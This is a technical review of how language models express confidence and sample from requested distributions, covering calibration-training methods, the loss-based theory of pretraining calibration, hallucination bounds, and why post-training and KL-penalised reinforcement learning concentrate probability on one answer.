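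The new confidence figures were still only moderately informative. RLCR had a Brier score of 0.21 on the first task, where lower is better, while a model that wrote 62% every time would have scored about 0.235. On other kinds of questions, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21 after training on the first task and 0.25 after training on maths. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

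Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of $2q-q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward written differently, so their experiment is a second test of it. On factual questions, training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The share of the model's mistakes with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The Brier score after training was 0.166, which is better than the 0.23 a model would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

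Wang and colleagues got a less encouraging result with RLCR on Qwen3-8B. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using a few high confidence values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They explain this by how reinforcement learning works. A model learns only from the confidence values it happens to write. If it has a probability $\pi_i$ of writing value $i$, and that value earns $u_i$ on average, the reward changes the value's logit in proportion to

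$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the model's average reward. If the model writes 40% once in a thousand answers, that value gets very little reinforcement even when it is the best report.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 0.7 for the right ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. This improved both calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

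Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning. They train the model to make the first number match the share of its attempts at that question that succeed, and the second match whether the particular answer is right. The table compares the calibration error of the second number for their 30-billion-parameter model with that of versions that state confidence only after answering. All of these models were trained on maths.

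| Test | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The maths results may be slightly too good, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report. The other three tests don't have this problem, and CALIBER did better than RLCR on all of them. But CALIBER still had a large error on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 5% of the answers right. A method that trains a single number on a mixture of the two targets had a slightly lower error there, at 0.374.

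On these three tests, reasoning on average raised the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model's confidence by 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when its answer was wrong. These changes are too small to correct a first estimate that is far off.

Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and calculate confidence from the gap between their logits:

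$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

This formula is the softmax function for two tokens. A model samples the number it writes, so a training algorithm can only reward or penalise the value that comes up. The formula gives an exact value that changes smoothly with the logits, so the algorithm can calculate how to adjust the network to reduce the error. This method is called CREDO.

Existing models lose some information when they write their confidence as a number. Fan and colleagues took the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward and replaced its written number with an average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The AUROC on maths rose from about 0.78 to 0.86 without retraining, so the averages ranked the model's answers better than its written numbers did. The calibration error hardly changed, at 0.19, and the model was still overconfident.

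In one training run, CREDO reached an AUROC of 0.93 on maths with a calibration error of 0.094. RLCR averaged 0.83 and 0.159 over three runs. CREDO also gives users finer control over which answers to accept, with 372 usable confidence thresholds on maths compared with 15 for RLCR. When users keep only the more confident half of the answers, 98.6% of CREDO's are right, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's. However, CREDO needs access to the logits, which many commercial products do not provide.

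RLCR's AUROC of 0.83 is well above the base model's 0.64, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding of no improvement. Both teams trained Qwen3-8B on the same maths problems, so the difference probably comes from the prompts or training settings. All the models in these training studies are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer or by flagging a doubtful step. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker while reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer cost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. With a probability $p$ of being right, the marker pays off when

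$$3.5p>5p-2(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is below about 57%.

After training, 59% of wrong answers included the warning marker, up from 38%. Average accuracy over six sets of questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of that gain in accuracy may have come from better formatting, because the share of responses with a proper final answer rose from 59% to almost 100%.

Tests often don't give models the option to abstain. In a study by Michael and colleagues, models hedged with replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" in 54 of tens of thousands of responses. The researchers had no rule for scoring these replies and excluded them. The prompts asked for an answer and a probability, so this count does not measure how often the models would abstain if they had the choice.

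When a test does allow abstention, one can calculate a guess rate, which is the share of questions the model answers wrongly out of all those it does not answer correctly:

$$\text{guess rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{abstained}}$$

The guess rate measures how readily a model answers instead of abstaining, not how well calibrated it is. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its guess rate is 100% if it never abstains. A model that abstains on 85 of 100 questions and gets 5 of the other 15 right has a guess rate of only 10.5%. If it states 95% confidence in each answer, its confidence is 62 points too high.

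## What next-token prediction teaches about probability

A base model learns its probabilities from a single task, predicting the next token of existing text. Developers train it to minimise cross-entropy loss. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61.

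Suppose that a certain context appears many times in the training text, and that A follows it in a share $f$ of cases and B in the rest. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its average loss in this context is

$$L(p)=-f\ln p-(1-f)\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$L'(p)=-\frac{f}{p}+\frac{1-f}{1-p}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=f$$

So the best probability for A is the frequency with which A follows in the text. If that frequency is 70%, the average loss is 0.61 at $p=0.7$, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9, but it rises to 2.07 when the model is nearly certain of A, at 0.999.

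The same result holds for whole texts. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss into two parts. One is fixed and depends only on how unpredictable the text is. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's distribution and the model's, which is zero only when the two match.

Most long contexts appear only once in the training data, so the network has to estimate frequencies from similar contexts, and its estimates are worse for rare text. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) trained models on artificial languages with known probabilities. The models gave too little probability to valid sequences, especially rare ones, and too much to rare ill-formed sequences.

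### Frequency in text and frequency in the world

A model that perfectly matched its training text would still not be a good sampler if the text didn't contain the requested frequencies, and often it doesn't. For example, people who need a "random" number tend to pick 7 or 42, so a model that matches their writing should overuse those numbers too.

This explanation for the models' favourite numbers is still conjecture, and measurements by Gu and colleagues give it only limited support. The researchers asked two base models for a uniform digit from 0 to 9 and read the token probabilities. Qwen3-8B-Base gave 7 a probability of 10.5% and OLMo3-7B-Base gave it 11.7%, compared with the correct 10%. The pretraining text may create a slight preference for 7 that later training strengthens, but neither model strongly preferred 7 after pretraining, at least with this prompt.

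In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) used arithmetic to test more directly the link between the digits in training text and the digits models write. Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many real data sets begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The researchers found a similar skew in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They then gave six open models problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits, and when an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

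Next, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1. On problems about roots, this cut the share of 1s in Mistral 7B's answers from 21.6% to 10.7%. The experiment shows that these neurons contribute to the bias, but not that the training text caused it, and Shao and colleagues do not claim that it did. They also report a correlation of 0.95 between the neurons' preferences and the digit frequencies in the text. But with only ten digits, any two lists that both decline from small digits to large ones will correlate strongly. The skew towards small digits also could not explain a preference for 7, which is fairly rare in text.

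Lovering and colleagues looked for a similar link in their marble problems. They counted how often each number in a prompt appears in a public collection of three trillion tokens. A larger difference in frequency between the two numbers was associated with a larger error for all eight base models, but with a smaller error for the GPT chat models.

Frequency may not be the cause in either case. Small numbers tend to be more common in text, so when two numbers differ greatly in frequency, one is often much larger than the other. A model that splits its probability evenly between the groups is then far off, while one that puts all of it on the larger group is nearly right.

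Text also misrepresents how common things are, because writers mention what is unusual and leave out what readers already assume. This tendency is called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) explains that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common, and that writers seldom mention that grass is green.

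*The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured the bias in text and found that writers state a colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. The effect of this bias on models is less certain. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that one possible reason models have trouble telling unlikely events from likely ones is that writers over-report the unlikely ones.

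Earlier studies found that small models, such as GPT-2, amplify reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. Its results suggest that very large models can overcome some of this bias, so a model's probabilities need not match simple word counts.

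Another possible cause is that writers usually report one outcome rather than a long run of coin flips, and they may choose the outcome that suits the story or write "heads" out of habit. Reporting single flips would not bias a model by itself, because a thousand writers who each honestly reported one flip would still produce about 500 heads. Gupta and colleagues, whose models all leaned towards heads, point out that some models encode "heads" as one token but "tails" as two, which suggests that "tails" is rarer in text. They did not compare this lean with the flips reported in any training corpus, so this explanation also remains untested.

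### From a stated number to a token probability

In the derivation above, the model learns a frequency from what followed the same context in the past. To follow an instruction to answer A 70% of the time, it also has to convert the stated percentage into a difference between logits. The logit of A minus the logit of B should be 0.85 for 70% and −0.85 for 30%, whatever words the two options are.

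To teach this rule, text would need many passages that state the probability of an outcome A and then report what happened. A would have to occur in 70% of the passages that gave it a 70% chance, and in 30% of those that gave it a 30% chance. Ordinary text seldom has this form. A forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain usually continues with the temperature or the wind, not with whether it rained. A textbook that describes a biased coin is more likely to follow with a calculation than with the result of a flip.

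None of these studies counted such passages, so their rarity is an assumption. But there is good evidence that the step is missing. In coin-flip tests by Gupta and colleagues, the base models kept heads at roughly 60% to 80% whatever percentage the prompt stated. Pythia models with 12 billion parameters followed the stated percentage no better overall than much smaller ones.

The models can produce other probabilities, since their predictions change when the prompt contains actual flips. This fits what they learn from text, where later items in a list often resemble earlier ones. But they lack a link between a described frequency and their own output. Baldelli and colleagues found that sampling improves when models are trained on prompts that state a distribution, paired with draws from it. This is consistent with ordinary text containing too few such examples.

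Showing models examples is also only a partial solution. In the coin test from *BayesBench* (2026), models saw up to 100 flips of coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

A base model may also continue the prompt without choosing one of the given options. In the marble problems, the base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours and the rest on other continuations.

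### Answers that take several tokens

Many answers share their first token. Gu and colleagues give the example of "move left" and "move right", where the choice comes only at the second word. When answers also differ in length, the right probabilities at each step are harder to work out.

The general rule, which Baldelli and colleagues use to build training targets, is to add up the target probabilities of all the answers that remain possible. If the model has written the prefix $s$, the next token $v$ should have probability

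$$q(v\mid s)=\frac{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s \text{ and then } v}{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s}$$

The end of the answer counts as a token too.

When a whole number is drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, each number has a probability of 1%. Some models, such as Llama 3.1, have single tokens for numbers with several digits, but a model that writes one digit at a time should give a first digit of 1 a probability of 12%, because 12 of the numbers begin with 1 (1, 10 to 19, and 100). Each digit from 2 to 9 begins 11 numbers.

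| Written so far | Required probabilities for the next token |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "1": 12%; "2" to "9": 11% each |
| 1 | End: 1/12; "0": 2/12; "1" to "9": 1/12 each |
| 10 | End: 1/2; "0": 1/2 |
| 4 | End: 1/11; "0" to "9": 1/11 each |
| 42 | End: 100% |
| 100 | End: 100% |

The probability of 42 is then 0.11 × 1/11 × 1 = 0.01, and the probability of 100 is 0.12 × 2/12 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.01.

One wrong step can distort the whole distribution. If the model chose every digit correctly but ended its answer after the first digit half the time, half of its answers would be single-digit numbers, instead of 9%. The required probabilities also change with the range. With an upper limit of 50, the probability of a first digit of 4 should rise from 11% to 22%, and the probability of a first digit of 5 should fall from 11% to 4%. None of these figures are in the prompt, so the model has to derive them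 from the word "uniform" and the two limits.

### What pretraining gets right

Pretraining produces good confidence calibration on many ordinary questions. Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked base models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

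Their explanation is based on the training loss. Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer for a certain set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the average loss for this part of the prediction from 0.696 to 0.673. If the network can easily learn this adjustment, training should already have made it.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence can lower the loss. They don't fully prove that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments. It is also unclear which adjustments are easy. To make "Paris" less likely, the model has to change the probability of its first word, before it has chosen a phrasing. The theory therefore predicts good calibration only when the model can estimate, from the question alone, which answers it is likely to give.

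More than 650 experiments on trivia and maths, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely support this. Each prompt included five worked examples. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were calibrated about as well as large ones. When base models reasoned step by step about maths, they were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of their answers. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the working.

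This kind of calibration is an average over many questions that resemble the training text. Prompts about a 70/30 coin make up a tiny part of that text, so a model can handle them badly while barely increasing its overall loss.

Good calibration doesn't prevent mistakes. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the best a model can do is give each of 365 days a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet a date drawn from them is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model could write "I don't know", but the loss is lowest when it does so only as often as people do in that context.

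Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a lower bound on the share of wrong responses. It applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays:

$$\text{error rate}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them whose fact appears only once, and $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. The share $s$ matters because it estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared in the training examples. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing.

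The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to responses above a certain threshold and how often such responses occur in the training text. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so pretraining should keep $\delta$ small.

For birthdays, $m$ is 364. With 100 million examples, of which 20% state a birthday that appears only once, the model's error rate would be at least about 18% minus $\delta$. This assumes error-free training text, and errors in real text would probably raise the rate. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could avoid all such errors by answering only from a database and otherwise declining, but its probabilities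 would then no longer match the text.

### Base models as samplers

Base models can spread their answers over several options, but they don't reliably give each option the requested share. West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that base models often sample better than their post-trained versions, including in games such as rock-paper-scissors. When sampling a digit uniformly, the two base models that Gu and colleagues tested had a total variation distance of only about 0.12 from the target.

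Uneven targets are harder to reproduce. Jang and colleagues made 200 calls per target to three base models. The table shows the total variation (TV) distances, and its last column gives the exact distance for an equal split over the options.

| Target | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 1 to 5 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
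| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

On the last target, no model did better than an equal split, which ignores the percentages in the prompt. On the target with two peaks, the models were only slightly better than an equal split. A moderate lean towards the first option could explain the much better scores on the 70/30 target.

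## How post-training concentrates probability on one answer

Base models are mediocre samplers, and instruction-tuned models are usually worse. Jang and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned versions of the three base models, using the same four target distributions and a fair coin. The table shows the mean TV over all five distributions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
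| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always returned the most likely answer would score 0.54, so the tuned Qwen model has collapsed completely onto one answer. The tuned Mistral model scored 0.73 on the target that puts 40% each on 1 and 5. Always answering 1 would score only 0.60, so Mistral must have favoured numbers that should be rare.

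Tuning lowered the error only on Llama's 70/30 draw, where a lean towards one side happens to fit the target. Llama's error on the fair coin rose from 0.05 to 0.41. Mistral's developers say they post-trained it to imitate example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so such reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

### Tracing the change through post-training

OLMo-2 is an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of training. Jang and colleagues tested each one on the same five targets:

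| Version of OLMo-2 | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After imitation of example answers | 0.321 |
| After direct preference optimization | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

The error rose at every stage, but least at the last.

They also varied the size of the change that post-training makes to the weights. With $\theta$ for the weights, they built models with

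$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the change by a quarter.

| $\alpha$ | OLMo-2, base to imitation stage | Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The probability of the top answer rose with $\alpha$, from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. Damage from exaggerating the weights probably doesn't explain the increase, because damage would tend to scatter a model's answers. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so the chat format can't explain it either.

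More training does not have this effect by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model further pretrained on trillions of tokens that contain no instructions. Its mean error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

Token probabilities show the same contrast. Gu and colleagues asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 uniformly at random, with written reasoning turned off in the post-trained models. OLMo3-7B-Base gave every digit a probability between 5.7% and 13.6%, while OLMo3-7B-Think gave 69% to 3 and 15% to 7. The post-trained Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits.

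West and Potts compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model generated 1,500 whole numbers from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform than those of the post-trained versions, although 7 was already the most common. Meta's instruction-tuned versions returned 7 most of the time. In lists of ten numbers, the base models repeated numbers about as often as chance predicts, while every post-trained version most often produced no repeats.

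The same models also played games against an opponent that could read their token probabilities and counter their most likely move. The scores below for the 70-billion-parameter models are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Tulu is an open post-training recipe.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
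| Tulu, imitation only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference optimization | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe with reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

As with OLMo-2, imitation caused some of the loss of variety, preference optimization caused more, and reinforcement learning added little. The loss also extends beyond random choices. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* compared simulated populations on tasks such as matching words with colours. Models trained on preferences generally varied less than base models or models trained only on instructions, and no model varied as much as people.

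These comparisons show that post-training makes sampling worse, but not which part of post-training is responsible. Each stage starts from the previous one, so the comparisons don't show what preference optimization would do to OLMo-2 without the imitation stage. Each stage also changes both the data and the training objective.

Jang and colleagues also used small models for their matched pairs, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and had no base versions of the leading commercial models to test. Larger size did not help in West and Potts's tests, where the 70-billion-parameter models were further from a uniform distribution than the 8-billion-parameter ones. But GPT-5.4 spreads its answers far more than GPT-4o does, so post-training does not inevitably produce concentration this extreme.

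### One accepted answer per prompt

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, so a model minimizes it by matching the frequencies in its examples. But a typical data set gives only one accepted answer to each prompt.

Suppose people would answer a question with A or B equally often, and the data set contains $n$ of their answers. If a model reproduces the frequencies in those $n$ answers exactly, the probability that two of its own answers match is, on average,

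$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2n}$$

Two independent answers from a model simulating a fair coin should match with probability 0.5. If the model reproduces the frequencies in its training examples, the average probability of a match is 0.505 with 100 examples and 0.55 with ten. With a single example it is 1, because the model always gives the one answer it has seen.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call this the collision probability and derive a general formula for its error. Let $p$ be the target distribution, $q$ the distribution that a model learns from a random set of examples, and $d$ the average difference between $q$ and $p$. Then

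$$E\Bigl[\sum_y q(y)^2\Bigr]-\sum_y p(y)^2=\sum_y \mathrm{Var}\bigl(q(y)\bigr)+\sum_y d(y)^2+2\sum_y p(y)\,d(y)$$

The first two terms on the right can only increase concentration, but the last can reduce it. If the target is 70/30 and the model still answers 50/50, the three terms are 0, 0.08 and −0.16, so its answers are too varied. Imitation can therefore make answers either too concentrated or too varied when data are scarce.

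More data should correct both overly uniform and overly varied answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had a typical collision probability 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, and fine-tuning moved both the overly varied and the overly uniform ones towards it.

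A model also generalises across prompts, so a thousand different coin-flip prompts, each paired with the result of one fair flip, could still teach it to answer heads and tails about equally often. But ordinary post-training data consist largely of requests with a fairly settled answer. A model may learn from them to commit to one answer even when the prompt asks for a random one. This is plausible, but none of these comparisons isolates that effect.

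There is better evidence that the source of the training examples affects output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3 through imitation, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. In the version that imitated answers from only two other models, diversity fell steeply during imitation. With examples from a broader range of sources, it fell most sharply during preference optimization. Suppressing the written reasoning lowered accuracy without restoring diversity, so the loss is in the weights.

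### The optimum of reinforcement learning

Later stages score a model's answers instead of showing it what to write. A reward model trained on human judgements, or an automatic checker, gives each answer $y$ a reward $r(y)$. Maximising the average reward is the simplest aim, but it gives a model no reason to produce anything except the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* criticises this aim because it leads to distribution collapse.

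Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The training objective becomes

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-b\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not change $J$, so its derivative has the same value $\lambda$ for every answer:

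$$r(y)-b\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}-b=\lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

For two answers A and B, this means

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(A)}{p_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r(A)-r(B))/b}$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for odds, with the reference model's odds as the prior odds and the difference in reward as the evidence. Direct preference optimization targets a distribution of the same form.

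Suppose the reference model assigns A and B equal probability, A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, and the penalty $b$ is 0.05. The odds of A over B become $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, so A gets 88% and B gets 12%. With a weaker penalty of $b=0.01$, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the same small difference in reward puts almost all the probability on A.

If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, whatever the value of $b$. Suppose the reference model answers A 35% of the time and B 15% of the time, and gives an unusable reply the other 50% of the time. A checker gives 1 point for either letter and 0 for anything else. With $b=0.05$, the unusable replies almost disappear, so A rises to 70% and B to 30%.

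Reinforcement learning would not correct a bad ratio. If the reference model answers A 95% of the time, the optimum keeps the odds at 19 to 1 even when the prompt asks for 70/30, because a checker that scores one answer at a time rewards A and B equally. Reinforcement learning also would not turn a moderate preference for one answer into near-certainty unless equally good answers earned different rewards or training failed to reach the optimum.

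### Raters who prefer typical text

Zhang and colleagues argue that human raters favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for being likely under the base model:

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/b}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/b}$$

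When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the model raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1. A 70/30 split in the reference probabilities becomes 84/16 with a power of 2 and 98.6/1.4 with a power of 5. A power of 5 has the same effect on a single token as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure predictability, and at 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

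This is good evidence that the ratings contain such a preference, but it doesn't show how much collapse the preference causes. Predictable answers may also be clearer, which would be a legitimate reason to rate them as more helpful. The estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

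West and Potts found similar evidence in poetry contests, where people compared poems by a base model and two post-trained versions, all with 70 billion parameters. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but its poem was the favourite on only one. People's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on such preferences would discourage originality, though the test covered only four topics.

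Typicality bias also leaves some results unexplained. Its predicted effect is to raise the reference model's probabilities to a power, which doesn't change their order, so both models should have the same most likely answer. But OLMo3-7B-Base gave the digit 4 slightly more probability than 3 (13.6% and 13.2%), while the post-trained model gave 3 a probability of 69% and 4 only 4%. This doesn't rule out the bias, because an earlier training stage may have changed the order before any training on preferences.

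The bias also can't directly explain the harm done by the imitation stage, because that stage uses no ratings. It could contribute indirectly if the example answers came from models already trained on ratings.

### The strength and type of the penalty

Human preferences for typical text are only one source of unequal rewards. A reward model may also give arbitrarily different scores to two equally good answers, and a weak penalty turns that difference into a large gap in probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty weight of $b=0.001$ as common. At that weight, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that were equally likely before training produces odds of more than $10^{43}$ to 1.

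In one of their simulations, a familiar answer earned 0.75 and a less familiar one earned 1. The logarithms of their reference probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95. The two answers end up equally likely when

$$b=\frac{1-0.75}{5.95-4.05}\approx 0.13$$

At $b=0.15$, the formula gives the familiar answer 56% of the probability and the other answer 44%. The familiar answer's share falls to 35% at $b=0.10$ and to about one in ten billion at $b=0.01$. Both answers keep a substantial probability only within a limited range of $b$, and that range depends on the scale of the rewards.

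Researchers disagree about whether the type of penalty also matters. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the usual training objective uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new model's answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that this choice causes collapse, because a model trained to minimise the reverse KL divergence tends to settle on one peak of the target distribution. A forward KL divergence averages over the target's answers and penalises the model for missing any of them.

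GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast holds when the model is too simple to match the target. A single bell curve can't fit two separate peaks, so it has to cover one or spread over both. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks with either divergence. They argue that the rewards, the reference model and the size of $b$ matter more than the direction of the divergence.

The experiments by Li and colleagues don't settle the matter. Their method raised average solution quality on a set of optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9%, but solution quality doesn't measure how evenly a model spreads its answers. The method also changes the target distribution and uses squared error instead of the forward KL divergence.

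*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that real networks may still collapse because they can't represent every possible distribution. If a network can't represent the ideal one, training leads to an imperfect alternative, and a small $b$ favours whichever makes the fewest mistakes.

Suppose a varied model gives valid answers 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the reference model, while a repetitive model is always valid but has a divergence of 3. If a valid answer earns a reward of 1 and the KL penalty has weight $b$, the models score $0.98-0.5b$ and $1-3b$ respectively. The repetitive model scores higher whenever $b$ is below 0.008. Optimizing this score would then give up nearly all the variety for two percentage points of validity, even though every valid answer earns the same reward.

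### Small leads that grow during training

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training itself can cause collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, and either number earned 1 point if the format was right. At the optimum, the ratio of 1s to 2s would have stayed the same as before training. But in all but one run, across several values of $b$, the model ended up giving only one number. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. The formula for the optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2.

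Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine how the probabilities change along the way. In their simplified model there is one logit per answer, and training follows the gradient of the average reward $\bar r$. The log odds between two answers then change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A\,(r_A-\bar r)-p_B\,(r_B-\bar r)$$

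Each answer's update is scaled by its probability, because training samples likelier answers more often. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B has 30%, and invalid replies make up the other 20%. If A and B each receive a reward of 1 and invalid replies receive 0, the average reward $\bar r$ is 0.8. The update is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and $\bar r$, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B. A's lead over B therefore grows even though both receive the same reward.

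Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable and that the odds grow exponentially is too strong when all valid replies earn the same reward. As the invalid replies disappear, $\bar r$ approaches 1 and both terms shrink towards zero. By the time invalid replies have fallen to 1%, the equation gives A about 78% and B about 21%, which is a clear drift towards A but not yet a collapse. If every possible reply, including the invalid ones, earned the same reward, the probabilities would not change.

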